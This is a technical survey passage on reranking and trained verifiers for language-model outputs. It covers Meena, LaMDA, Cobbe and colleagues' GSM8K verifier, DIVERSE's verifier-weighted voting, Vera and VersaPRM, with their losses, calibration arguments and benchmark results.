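In *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot*, Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues (2020) used sample-and-rank to help Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, avoid bland replies such as "I don't know", a common fault of neural chatbots. Meena sampled 20 replies at a temperature of 0.88 and returned the most probable one. The fairly high temperature let specific words such as names into the replies. Beam search found more probable replies, but they were dull. When asked why it liked the ocean, the model using beam search gave ten nearly identical replies, saying that it didn't like the ocean but loved it. All ten had higher length-normalised scores than any of ten sampled replies, which mentioned snorkelling, fish and Hawaii.

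Crowd workers judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. Choosing the most probable of 20 candidates, instead of generating only one, raised the average of the two percentages by about 10 points. With 400 candidates, fewer replies made sense than with 20, and specificity was only slightly higher. Adiwardana and colleagues suggested that future work try other ranking functions.

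Nichols, Gao and Gomez (2020), in *Collaborative Storytelling with Large-scale Neural Language Models*, trained a separate ranker for a game in which a person and a model take turns adding sentences to a story. The generator, the 774-million-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-2, sometimes wrote badly formed or incoherent sentences. A larger model would have needed much more memory for a modest gain, whereas a ranker lets the user improve quality by using more computation to sample more candidates.

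At each of the model's turns, a person chose among nine continuations it had written and one string of random words, which served to catch careless workers. The ranker, a second copy of GPT-2, learned to predict these choices. It gives each continuation $j$ a score $z_j$, and a softmax over the ten scores gives the probability that the person picks continuation $c$:

$$P(\text{choice} = c) = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{j=1}^{10}\exp(z_j)}$$

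Adding the same amount to all ten scores leaves these probabilities unchanged, so the ranker learns only how the continuations in a set compare with each other, which is all it needs to choose among them.

On new stories, the ranker picked the person's choice 23.3% of the time. A random pick would match 10% of the time, or 11% if it avoided the random words. Agreement is a strict measure because several continuations can be equally good. In a separate test, crowd workers found 39.8% of the generator's continuations acceptable, and 62 of the ranker's 100 picks. Nichols and colleagues did not compare the ranker with selection by the generator's own probability, so its gain over an average candidate does not show that training a ranker was necessary.

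Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, started from Meena's method. Before fine-tuning, their chatbot sampled 16 replies and ranked them by log-likelihood and length. They then collected crowd workers' ratings of whether replies were sensible, specific, interesting and safe, and trained the model to predict the ratings. Each training example contains a conversation, a reply, the name of a quality and a rating of 0 or 1, and only the rating counts in the loss. One model can therefore both write and score replies, and each score costs only a few extra tokens. The program discards replies with a low predicted safety rating and returns the one with the highest value of

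$$3\,P(\text{sensible}) + P(\text{specific}) + P(\text{interesting})$$

Thoppilan and colleagues wanted better and safer conversation. They point out that pre-training teaches a model only to predict the next token, on text that includes both safe and unsafe examples. Making the model larger improved the quality of its replies but hardly their safety, while fine-tuning improved both. They used the scorer both to rank replies and to select 800,000 turns of conversation for fine-tuning the generator, so the improvement did not come from ranking alone.

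### Generate & Rank

Labeling solutions in mathematics takes less work than collecting human ratings, because a program can compare a candidate's answer with the reference. Shen and colleagues used these labels to train a ranker for solutions that consist only of an arithmetic expression, such as 25 × 12 / 20, with no written reasoning. They gave the reason already described, that likelihood training does not explicitly teach a model to reject an expression with a small mistake.

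Their generator and ranker share one network, mBART, a multilingual model that reads a problem and writes an expression. To rank an expression, the program runs the problem and the complete expression through the network. A small classifier then reads the network's state at the last token and outputs a probability $r$ that the expression is correct. Training minimises the sum of two losses, each averaged over its own examples:

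$$J = -\log P(s^{*} \mid x)\; -\; \big[\,y\log r(x,s) + (1-y)\log(1 - r(x,s))\,\big]$$

The first term makes the reference expression $s^{*}$ more probable. The bracketed term trains the ranker on an expression $s$ with label $y$, which is 1 if the value of $s$ matches the reference and 0 otherwise.

Many of the wrong expressions come from the generator, which lists its ten most probable expressions by beam search. Others come from a program that alters the reference expression by changing a number or an operator, deleting a number, replacing a number with a small calculation, or swapping the two sides of an operation. The program computes the value of every altered expression before labelling it, because some changes, such as swapping the two sides of an addition, leave the answer correct. Shen and colleagues produced a new set of expressions after each pass over the training data.

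They tested the method on Math23K, a collection of 23,162 Chinese word problems. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Training | Generator alone | With the ranker |
|---|---|---|
| Generator and ranker trained separately | 80.8 | 83.2 |
| Generator and ranker trained jointly | 83.4 | 85.4 |

Training with the ranking loss raised the generator's accuracy by 2.6 points, even when the ranker did not choose the answer. Using the ranker to choose added another 2.0 points. If the generator alone returned the top result of its beam search, as is usual, the second gain comes from choosing by a trained score instead of the generator's probability.

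The choice of wrong examples affected accuracy more than either of these changes did. When Shen and colleagues trained the ranker on expressions drawn at random from the training data, accuracy was 75.2%, lower than for the plain generator without a ranker. Using the generator's own expressions raised it to 84.2%, and adding the altered references raised it to 85.4%. This supports their argument about small mistakes, because a ranker that has seen only unrelated wrong expressions is unlikely to learn to distinguish 25 × 12 / 20 from 25 × 20 / 12. When they kept the same expressions throughout training, accuracy fell to 83.1%, possibly because the ranker memorised the wrong ones.

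The full method helped most with long expressions. Compared with plain mBART, it gained 0.6 points on problems with one operation, 2.1 with two, 7.9 with three, 10.6 with four and 17.6 with five. Longer expressions give more chances for a mistake, so this too is consistent with the argument. However, problems with five operations made up only 3.4% of the test set, and the accuracies on them, 41.2% for plain mBART and 58.8% for the full method, match 14 and 20 correct answers out of 34.

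### Why Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier

In concurrent work, Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier for solutions written in ordinary language. They stressed that one mistake can ruin a long solution, because the language models of the time wrote one token after another and had no means of correcting an earlier error. This is less true of more recent models, which learn to check and revise their work within a long chain of reasoning. The argument also explains only why single attempts fail, not why choosing among many attempts takes a trained verifier. The model might assign low probability to solutions that contain a mistake, in which case its own probabilities could help identify the correct ones.

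Their next reason was that increasing model size alone would improve accuracy too slowly. They fine-tuned GPT-3 models of several sizes on GSM8K and extrapolated the trend. Solving 80% of the problems would have taken a model with about $10^{16}$ parameters, some 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3, or at least a hundred times as much training data for the largest GPT-3. They therefore wanted a method whose accuracy improves faster with size and data.

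They also argued that checking a solution is easier than writing one. If so, a verifier should be able to recognise correct solutions that a generator of the same size seldom writes.

Cobbe and colleagues do not include poor calibration among these reasons. They use the word "uncalibrated" only for a generator that has trained too long, to explain why repeated sampling finds fewer correct solutions. The following year, in their footnote on near-equal probabilities, Wang and colleagues used poor calibration to explain why both this verifier and LaMDA's ranker were trained. That explanation fits LaMDA even less well, because its ranker had to find sensible, interesting and safe replies, and the probability of a text does not measure those qualities however well calibrated it is.

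The footnote fits better if "not well calibrated" means only that the generator's probability is a poor guide to quality. In that loose sense, the phrase describes an assumption behind all the trained rankers. Shen and colleagues came closest to stating this assumption, but they were concerned with telling correct expressions from nearly correct ones, which is discrimination, not calibration. Neither they nor Cobbe and colleagues measured their generators' calibration.

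### Training the verifier step by step

Cobbe and colleagues used GPT-3 models with 6 billion and 175 billion parameters. In most experiments, the generator and the verifier had the same size. The procedure has four steps:

1. Fine-tune GPT-3 on the 7,500 GSM8K training problems and their human-written solutions for two epochs, that is, two passes over the data. The result is the generator.
2. Sample 100 solutions to each training problem at a temperature of 0.7, and label each one correct or incorrect by its final answer. This yields 750,000 labelled solutions.
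3. Train the verifier on these solutions for one epoch, starting from a copy of the generator.
4. For each new problem, sample 100 solutions, score them with the verifier and return the one with the highest score.

A calculator program filled in the results of calculations that the generator wrote in a special notation, which removed many arithmetic slips.

The generator trains for only two epochs because longer training reduces the variety of its solutions. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter model for 100 epochs, its accuracy with a single guess rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply. They attributed the fall to overconfidence, which Chen and colleagues later measured in models fine-tuned on MATH. A verifier needs at least one correct solution to choose from,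 so the best generator to use with it is not the one with the highest single-guess accuracy.

The verifier is itself a language model with a small addition. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one token of the vocabulary for the verifier's score. The network's logit for that token, after multiplication by one trained number and addition of another, is the score $v_k$ after the $k$th token of the solution. If $y$ is 1 for a solution with the right final answer and 0 for any other, the loss for one solution is

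$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}(v_k - y)^2$$

In the verifier's training data, every token of a solution has the same label, even the tokens before the first mistake. Cobbe and colleagues also trained the verifier with the ordinary language-modelling loss on the human-written solutions, using equal amounts of language-modelling and verification data. This improved the verifier, presumably because a model that has learned how solutions are usually written can better tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

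They also trained a verifier that gives only one score, at the end of the solution. It learned faster at first but soon overfitted, while the verifier that scores every token kept improving and ended up more accurate. They suggest that scoring every token encourages the model to judge the reasoning throughout, whereas a single score can be learned by memorising final answers. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to reduce overfitting, brought the single-score verifier to about the same accuracy as the one that scores every token.

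### What the squared error teaches

Unlike the generator's next-token loss, the verifier's loss depends on whether a solution is correct. Consider one opening of a solution to one problem, and suppose that a fraction $q$ of the generator's solutions with this opening end in the right answer. If the verifier gives the opening a score $v$, its average squared error is $(v-q)^2 + q(1-q)$, by the same algebra as for the Brier score. The error is therefore smallest when $v = q$. The ideal score after $k$ tokens is

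$$v_k = P(\text{final answer correct} \mid x, t_1, \dots, t_k)$$

Yu, Gao and Wang (2023) proved this in *OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* by setting the derivative of the total loss to zero. In reinforcement learning, such an estimate of future success is called a value.

Suppose a generator solves a problem in 40% of its attempts. Half of the attempts begin by adding two numbers, and 70% of those succeed. The other half begin by multiplying them, and 10% of those succeed. An ideal verifier gives a score of 0.4 before the first step, then 0.7 after the addition or 0.1 after the multiplication. The generator gives both openings a probability of 0.5, so its own probabilities do not distinguish them.

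The target depends on the generator as well as on the text. A stronger generator might recover from the multiplication more often, which would raise the ideal score for that opening. Once the solution is complete, the ideal score no longer depends on the generator, because it is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a whole solution is usually the prediction at its last token, as *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) explains.

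A real verifier falls short of this ideal because it cannot always determine the right answer. Its best score for a solution is the success rate among all the solutions it cannot distinguish from that one. If 65% of the solutions with tidy steps and a plausible final number are correct, and the verifier can detect nothing more, a score of 0.65 minimises its loss. Such scores are calibrated on the training distribution but can still be poor at distinguishing correct candidates from incorrect ones.

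The squared error also rewards a verifier for estimating how hard a problem is, which does not help it choose among solutions to the same problem. In the earlier example of an easy problem with a success rate of 80% and a hard one with 20%, giving every solution its problem's success rate instead of 0.5 lowers the average squared error from 0.25 to 0.16, but all solutions to a problem still get the same score. The softmax that Nichols and colleagues used does not reward this, since it compares only continuations of the same story.

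Cobbe and colleagues found that replacing the squared error with cross-entropy made a negligible difference. One reason to expect this is that the average cross-entropy is also smallest at $v = q$.

The proof applies to an ideal minimum, and a finite sample can be far from it. With 100 solutions per problem, many are unique after the first few dozen tokens. If a text occurs only once, its observed success rate is its own label, 0 or 1, so a network that fitted the training data perfectly would memorise labels. A network produces useful probabilities only to the extent that it treats similar solutions to different problems alike.

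Yu and colleagues tested whether the scores of unfinished solutions are useful. Their program samples several continuations after each step and continues from those with the highest scores. They applied it to the Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers by arithmetic to get 24. A 7-billion-parameter generator solved 11% of the puzzles with greedy decoding and 11.7% with a majority vote over 100 solutions. It solved 78.7% with a search that was guided by a trained verifier and considered 20 partial solutions per step.

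### Gains from size and training data

On the full training set, the 6-billion-parameter generator with its verifier slightly outperformed the fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model without one. Cobbe and colleagues describe the gain as equivalent to making the model 30 times larger. But the smaller system generated 100 solutions per problem, while the larger model generated only one. Generating and scoring 100 solutions with 6 billion parameters takes about seven times as much computation as generating one with 175 billion, if the solutions are equally long.

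Wang and colleagues list the 175-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K as 35% after fine-tuning alone and 55% with a verifier of the same size. OpenAI gave the same problems to a small sample of children aged 9 to 12, who scored 60%.

These comparisons include neither ranking by probability (sample-and-rank) nor majority voting, so the 20-point gain is the joint effect of sampling many solutions and choosing among them with a verifier. Ranking by probability probably would not have achieved as much, since in later results it helped code-davinci-001 far less than voting did. Voting would have been the more demanding comparison, but Wang and colleagues introduced it only after the verifier paper.

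With few training problems, the verifier did not help. Cobbe and colleagues believe that a verifier trained on a small dataset memorises the answers before it learns anything general about correct reasoning. All correct solutions to a problem share the same answer, so 500 problems would give 50,000 labelled solutions but only 500 answers to remember. A verifier that remembered them could label every training solution without looking at the reasoning, but they would not help it judge solutions to new problems. The larger verifier needed fewer problems than the smaller one to beat fine-tuning, and the advantage of verification grew with more data at both sizes.

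Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier. Verification worked well even when the verifier was much smaller than the generator. They suspected from this that the verifier often relies on "relatively coarse heuristics" to tell a given generator's solutions apart, rather than checking them thoroughly.

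One of their examples supports the suspicion. Jeff and Brad divide 100 dollars, and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad, so Jeff gets 80 dollars. The solution that the 6-billion-parameter verifier ranked first of 100 candidates gave Jeff 400 dollars, more than there was to divide. A verifier that checked the answer against the problem should have given this solution a low score, even if none of the other candidates was correct.

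Other examples look more like real checking. In one solution, the amounts spent were 64, 16 and 8 dollars, but the text gave the total as 64. The 175-billion-parameter verifier's score fell after that mistake. In another, the reasoning was flawed but the final answer was right, and the verifier gave it a low score even though such solutions count as correct in training. Cobbe and colleagues picked these examples by hand, so they don't show how often a verifier catches such mistakes.

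The size comparison is also weak evidence that the verifier relies on heuristics. A larger generator produces more correct solutions, so even a crude verifier has a better chance of returning one. The result could therefore reflect the generator's coverage more than how the verifier works.

### More candidates and votes among the best

For the 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose with the number of candidates up to 400 and then fell. With a perfect verifier, more candidates could not lower accuracy, so the fall must come from the verifier's errors. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a longer search is more likely to find wrong solutions that the verifier scores highly, and that this eventually outweighs the benefit of searching. They used 100 candidates in most experiments because this gave most of the benefit with a moderate amount of computation. Meena's replies also made less sense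 with 400 candidates than with 20, although it ranked them by the generator's own probability rather than with a trained verifier.

Letting several highly ranked solutions vote on the final answer improved accuracy further. Counting only the top three to five worked best with 100 candidates, and counting about the top 30 worked best with 3,200. A vote probably helps because a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly has less influence when its answer needs support from others. But counting too many candidates includes solutions that the verifier rightly scored low.

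### Small models with a verifier

Two years later, *TinyGSM* (Liu, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023) reported a score above 80% on GSM8K with a generator and a verifier of 1.3 billion parameters each. Cobbe and colleagues had extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would need $10^{16}$ parameters to reach 80%. Much of the improvement came from better training data. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, wrote 12.3 million problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions in Python. After fine-tuning on them, the generator solved 68.2% of the test problems with one attempt at each.

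Liu and colleagues saved the real GSM8K training problems for the verifier. They sampled 48 solutions to each problem, labelled each by whether its final answer was correct, and trained the verifier to predict the label at every token. Choosing among 48 candidates with this verifier raised accuracy to 81.5%, above the 77.4% of GPT-3.5, which had written the generator's training data. Majority voting did not help these models much. An earlier version of the generator produced at least one correct solution in 32 samples for 94% of problems, so the verifier achieved roughly half of the possible gain over a single attempt.

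Accuracy rose from 78.9% to 81.5% when the verifier's labelled training solutions came from three stages of the generator's training instead of one. The solutions from the earlier stages were worse, but they probably gave the verifier a wider range of mistakes to learn from.

The next table gives accuracy in per cent for each combination of sizes.

| Verifier size | Generator with 125 million parameters | Generator with 350 million | Generator with 1.3 billion |
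|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 68.9 | 68.8 | 71.7 |
| 350 million | 67.3 | 71.3 | 78.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 76.1 | 79.2 | 81.5 |

Here, verifier size mattered more than generator size, the reverse of what Cobbe and colleagues had found. The smallest generator with the largest verifier reached 76.1%, compared with 71.7% for the largest generator with the smallest verifier. The gap was narrower on SVAMP, at 74.1% compared with 72.2%.

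The two studies' results probably differ because the generators in TinyGSM were nearly equal. With a single attempt, the smallest solved 63.1% of the GSM8K problems and the largest 68.2%, so enlarging the generator added little. Liu and colleagues noted that their result goes against the intuition that verifying a solution is easier than generating one. Neither study tests that intuition directly, because accuracy after selection also depends on the generator's coverage.

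Liu and colleagues also had doubts about how their verifier works, so they examined its score after each token in three solutions to a problem about a car's range on a full tank. The final score was right for all three. In two solutions, the earlier scores matched what a person would think, but in the third, which reached the right answer by a roundabout calculation, they made little sense. Liu and colleagues concluded that the verifier relies on patterns in its generator's solutions that may not hold elsewhere. The patterns do seem to carry over between closely related generators, since a 350-million-parameter verifier trained on solutions from the 350-million-parameter generator brought the largest generator to 78.1%, almost the same as the 78.3% in the table.

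## Verifiers in commonsense reasoning and votes weighted by a verifier

Cobbe and colleagues mostly used their verifier to pick one solution, regardless of how many candidates agreed with it. In *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Step-Aware Verifier*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2022) combined a verifier with majority voting, which on its own counts agreement without assessing how good each solution looks. They tested the method, called DIVERSE, on commonsense questions as well as arithmetic.

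### How DIVERSE works

The generators were three OpenAI models: davinci (the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3) and its successors text-davinci-002 and code-davinci-002. For each question, the program built five prompts with different worked examples and sampled 20 solutions from each at a temperature of 0.5, for a total of 100 candidates. Li and colleagues expected correct answers to persist more often than mistakes when the examples changed. CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA lack enough worked examples, so the generator wrote 1,000 of its own, and the program kept only reasoning that ended in the right answer.

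The verifier is DeBERTa-v3-large, a text classifier with about 400 million parameters. It reads a question and one candidate solution, and outputs the probability that its final answer is right. Li and colleagues trained one verifier per task on candidate solutions to 1,000 questions, labelled correct or incorrect based on their final answers.

They also trained it on labels for single steps, which a program assigned without human help. The program labels every step of a successful solution as correct. It compares each step of a failed solution with the steps of successful solutions to the same question, and labels the first step without a match, and everything after it, as wrong. For example, if the successful solutions compute 7, then 9, then 18, and a failed solution computes 7, 9 and 8, the failed solution is labeled wrong from its third step on. For arithmetic, the program compares intermediate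 results. For other tasks, a separate language model judges whether two steps mean the same thing. The method mislabels valid steps that no successful solution took, and bad steps in solutions that reached the right answer by luck.

Step labels had little effect on accuracy. They raised it by 0.6 to 1.1 points on CommonsenseQA and changed it by −0.8 to +1.3 points on GSM8K.

### The weighted vote

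If $v(s_i)$ is the verifier's score for candidate $s_i$ and $a_i$ is that candidate's final answer, the program returns the answer with the largest total

$$V(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = a]\; v(s_i)$$

In the following invented case with six candidates, three ways of choosing return three different answers.

| Final answer | Verifier scores | Votes | Highest score | Sum of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
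| 20 | 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 | **3** | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 23 | 0.8, 0.7 | 2 | 0.8 | **1.5** |
| 25 | 0.95 | 1 | **0.95** | 0.95 |

Majority voting returns 20, best-of-N returns 25 and the weighted vote returns 23.

The sum for an answer equals its number of votes times the average score of its candidates. With many candidates, $V(a)/N$ therefore approaches $P(a \mid x)$ times that average. In the earlier example of a wrong answer with 45% of the probability and a right one with 30%, the right answer wins in the long run if its average score is more than 1.5 times that of the wrong answer. Li and colleagues give a real example from StrategyQA, a question about whether one could visit the New York Public Library and the Six Flags Great Escape amusement park on the same day. Of 100 candidates from code-davinci-002, 62 had the answer no and 38 had the correct answer, yes. The weighted vote chose yes, so the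 average score for yes must have been more than 1.63 times the average for no.

A verifier that gives candidates nearly equal scores does little harm, because weighting by those scores barely changes the vote, as happened for Wang and colleagues. But in a weighted vote, the values of the scores matter as well as their order. Two candidates with the same answer and scores of 0.6 outvote one with a score of 0.9, by 1.2 to 0.9. Squaring the scores keeps their order but reverses the result, with 0.72 for the pair and 0.81 for the single candidate.

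*Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that weighted voting can remain suboptimal however many candidates one samples, even with exact scores. The theorem allows scores between 0 and 1, so a common, mediocre response can outweigh a rare, excellent one. If exact scores were always 0 or 1 and served as the weights, wrong answers would have no weight. A trained verifier, however, gives many wrong solutions middling scores.

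The weighted vote has worked well in mathematics. On AIME 2024 problems, *Putting the Value Back in RL* (2025) found that it beat both plain voting and best-of-N with eight or more candidates. *Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) tested a small verifier on MATH500 with only two candidates per problem. The weighted vote scored 72.7%, compared with 71.0% for greedy decoding and 70.0% for plain voting, which cannot settle a disagreement between two candidates.

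### What the verifier added

The table gives the percentage accuracy of DIVERSE without step labels. All three columns use 20 candidates from each of five prompts.

| Benchmark | Generator | Plain vote | Verifier alone | Weighted vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | davinci | 21.3 | 27.0 | 30.6 |
| GSM8K | text-davinci-002 | 61.3 | 62.7 | 68.9 |
| GSM8K | code-davinci-002 | 80.0 | 65.9 | 82.3 |
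| CommonsenseQA | davinci | 57.4 | 74.1 | 75.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | text-davinci-002 | 77.3 | 77.9 | 79.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | code-davinci-002 | 75.4 | 78.8 | 78.8 |

On GSM8K with code-davinci-002, the verifier alone did 14.1 points worse than plain voting, but weighting the votes by its scores did 2.3 points better. One overrated solution does less damage when an answer needs support from several, as in Cobbe and colleagues' votes among the top solutions. Cutting the training questions from 1,000 to 250 lowered accuracy by about two points, which Li and colleagues present as a minor loss, though it is nearly as large as the gain over plain voting.

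On CommonsenseQA with davinci, almost all of the gain came from the verifier, and voting added 0.9 points. The last row is less certain because Li and colleagues give the plain vote of code-davinci-002 on CommonsenseQA as 75.4% in one place and 78.8% in another. If the higher figure is right, weighting the votes added nothing there.

On StrategyQA, the full method raised accuracy from 65.6% to 66.3% with davinci, from 69.8% to 74.8% with text-davinci-002 and from 77.6% to 78.6% with code-davinci-002. These gains overstate the verifier's effect, because the voting baseline drew all 100 candidates from one prompt, while the full method used five. On GSM8K, the full method gained 5.6 points over the same baseline with code-davinci-002, and 3.3 of those points came from using five prompts.

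### Right answers from bad reasoning

Li and colleagues attributed the weaker commonsense results to multiple choice, because some of the generator's own worked examples reached the right option through invalid reasoning and the filter could not remove them. *STaR* (2022), which inspired this way of making examples, had already reported that tasks with a high chance of guessing right, such as yes-no decisions, produce many poor explanations. It left open how to filter them.

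The verifier's training labels have the same flaw. Suppose that a fraction $r$ of solutions reason correctly and reach the right answer, and that the rest guess evenly among $k$ options. The share of "correct" labels that belong to bad reasoning is then

$$\frac{(1-r)/k}{r + (1-r)/k} = \frac{1-r}{kr + 1 - r}$$

With $r = 0.6$, this share is 12% for five options and 25% for two. If only 30% of solutions have correct reasoning, it rises to 32% and 54%. When the answer can be any number, $k$ is large and the share is close to zero.

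Models often guess better than chance. A model that can rule out three of five options has a 1/2 chance of guessing correctly instead of 1/5. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) calls the accuracy gained this way elimination credit and removes some of it by pooling the options of several questions. Pooling five questions with four options each lowers the chance that a blind guess is correct from 1/4 to 1/20. The paper proposes pooling for testing models, but labelling a verifier's training data this way would reduce the share of false labels at $r = 0.6$ from 14% to 3%.

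These labels misjudge the reasoning, but they correctly record whether the final answer was right, which is what the verifier has to predict. When flawed reasoning reaches the right answer, the verifier learns to penalise such reasoning less. Suppose a verifier detects flawed reasoning perfectly but does not know the answers. It minimises its squared error by giving flawed solutions a score equal to their success rate, which is 0.5 with two options, 0.2 with five and nearly 0 for open numerical answers. A sound solution then gets only twice the weight of a flawed one on a yes-no question. If all the flawed solutions agree on the wrong answer, the sound ones must make up more than a third of the candidates to win the vote on a yes-no question and more than a sixth with five options, but only a few are needed when the answer is a number. This would explain why weighting helped so little on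 StrategyQA, even with a good verifier.

Hand-checked solutions confirm that the question format affects how often a right answer comes with bad reasoning. Song, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, put 300 problems from GSM8K and 300 short deduction puzzles from bAbI into several formats and had people check every reasoning step. On puzzles that proposed a wrong answer and asked whether it was true, GPT-4o correctly said "false" 97.0% of the time, but its reasoning was fully correct in only 68.3% of cases. At least 30% of its right answers therefore came with bad reasoning, because a model that works out a wrong result will still reject a different wrong one. With five options, the figures were 79.0% and 74.3%, so at least 6% of its right answers came with bad reasoning. On GSM8K problems with five options,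 GPT-4o reasoned correctly more often than it chose the right option, so a model can also reason correctly and still choose the wrong option.

In mathematics, lucky answers are more common on harder problems. Li and colleagues had people read three solutions to each of 100 GSM8K problems that code-davinci-002 had answered correctly, and every step was correct. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found almost no mismatches between reasoning and answer on MATH500, but many when models had to say which of two responses people prefer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes a solution to a harder problem, from AIME, that stated the right answer without any intermediate calculation. Lee, Lee and colleagues, in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025), studied ProcessBench, a set of mathematical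 solutions with human step labels that includes olympiad problems. They found that 15.3% of the solutions had a wrong step but a right final answer. They treat these as cases where the model recovered from a mistake, so not all of them are luck.

### A verifier that answers the question itself

On CommonsenseQA with davinci, the verifier beat plain voting by 16.7 points. False labels cannot explain this gain, but the verifier may have ignored the reasoning and recognised the right option.

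DeBERTa can judge an answer option without reading a solution. In *Human Parity on CommonsenseQA*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned the same DeBERTa-v3-large to score each option from the question and the option alone. It answered 84.6% of the development questions correctly, compared with 73.0% for a fine-tuned GPT-3. The highest score in any DIVERSE experiment on CommonsenseQA was 79.9%, though the comparison with DIVERSE is not quite fair because Xu and colleagues trained on all 9,741 training questions and the DIVERSE verifier was trained on 1,000.

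Adding retrieved facts, dictionary definitions and similar training questions raised the figure to 91.2%, which Li and colleagues list as the best earlier result on the benchmark. Many of the facts came from ConceptNet, the database of everyday relations that was also used to build CommonsenseQA's questions. A combination of several such models scored 89.4% on the test questions, just above the human score of 88.9%.

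The DIVERSE results fit this explanation. A verifier that works out the answer independently should score about the same whichever model generates the candidates. On CommonsenseQA, the verifier alone scored 74.1%, 77.9% and 78.8% with the three generators, although their greedy accuracies ranged from 48.2% to 73.4%. Its scores were also similar across generators on CLUTRR, a test that asks how two characters in a short story are related and lists the possible relations. They ranged from 93.2% to 95.9%, while plain voting never exceeded 45.9%. On GSM8K, by contrast, the verifier alone scored 27.0%, 62.7% and 65.9%, closely following the generator's accuracy.

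Part of this contrast comes from coverage. With a weak generator, one hundred candidates will often include the right option out of five but may never include the right number. The verifier still has to pick the right candidate, so it must be using either the reasoning or facts encoded in its weights. Training it on questions and final answers without the reasoning would show which, but Li and colleagues do not report such a test.

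Lee and colleagues ran a related experiment in mathematics. They took solutions with a wrong step but a right answer, kept the final step, and replaced the intermediate steps with steps from other solutions. Verifiers trained only on final answers became much less accurate, and the larger ones lost more accuracy. So in mathematics, such verifiers use the intermediate steps. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment on CommonsenseQA.

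Answering the question may also be the only way to check a commonsense answer. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) prompted 37 models to check one another's solutions on nine benchmarks, without training any of them as verifiers. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted solutions that were right, minus the share of all solutions that were right. Gains were larger on GSM8K, AIME, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on CommonsenseQA and other knowledge tests. One can check a finished Sudoku without being able to solve it, but checking where people keep an object takes the same knowledge as answering. Gains were also larger when the model checking a solution came from a different family than the model that wrote it. DeBERTa and davinci are from different families, and a DeBERTa verifier may have helped davinci mainly because it contained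 knowledge that davinci lacked.

### Vera, a scorer for commonsense statements

In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model solely to make this kind of direct judgement. The model, built on the 5-billion-parameter encoder of Google's T5, takes one statement as input and outputs the probability that it is true. It is given no reasoning and does not retrieve any information.

Liu and colleagues trained their verifier on about 7 million statements. Some came from 19 question sets, with each answer option merged into its question. Others came from two databases of everyday knowledge, where a program made false statements by swapping in a random subject. To get more false statements, they had a small language model write 50 answers to a question and took the three least probable, provided each had a probability below 0.15. Treating low probability as a sign of error is risky because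 of surface form competition, but they chose the threshold after inspecting examples by hand.

The training combines three losses. The first is the usual cross-entropy on whether a single statement is true. The second applies a softmax to the statements made from one question and trains the model to rank the true one first, much as Nichols and colleagues had done with story continuations. The third pushes the network's internal representations of true and false statements apart. Removing the single-statement loss hurt accuracy most on yes-no questions, while the softmax loss helped most with multiple choice, where the model has to choose among statements from the same question.

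Vera was overconfident at first, so Liu and colleagues applied temperature scaling, fitted to minimise ECE on held-out questions from the training benchmarks. After that, ECE was at most 3% on yes-no benchmarks, including ones whose training questions Vera had never seen, and at most 8% on three collections of statements written by language models. The 8% figure is more relevant because those collections are closer to what a verifier has to judge.

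Vera's average accuracy was 85.5% on benchmarks it had trained on, and 81.7% and 83.4% on two groups of new ones. The best competitor, the instruction-tuned model Flan-T5, scored 79.5%, 77.6% and 78.9%. Vera also improved the answers of a question-answering model, which scored 60.5% by itself, 67.4% with background statements written by GPT-3, and 70.7% with only the statements that Vera scored above 0.5.

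Liu and colleagues then collected 27 commonsense errors by ChatGPT and wrote a corrected version of each. Vera flagged 74% of the errors, and 91% of the statements it flagged were wrong. It gave a score of 0.04 to the claim that a marble would sink in mercury because the marble is less dense, and 0.96 to the correction. But it gave 0.86 to the false claim that a lunar eclipse can follow a solar eclipse the next day. Vera is not very robust to paraphrase and negation. It is also not built for long texts, so it can check a conclusion or a single premise but not a chain of reasoning.

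### Mathematical verifiers outside mathematics

If checking an answer requires knowledge of its subject, a verifier trained on mathematics should help little in law or history. *VersaPRM* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on MMLU-Pro, a set of college-level multiple-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 16 solutions per question, and two open verifiers, trained to score the steps of mathematical solutions, supplied the weights for a vote. The table gives the accuracy of plain voting, in per cent, and the change from weighting, in percentage points.

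| Subject | Plain vote | Weighted by Math-Shepherd | Weighted by Qwen2.5-Math-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 62.4 | +1.7 | +4.8 |
| Physics | 58.5 | +3.3 | +2.9 |
| Chemistry | 58.7 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Law | 35.9 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
| History | 49.2 | +0.7 | +0.2 |
| Philosophy | 44.8 | −0.1 | +0.3 |
| All except mathematics | 56.6 | +0.4 | +0.7 |

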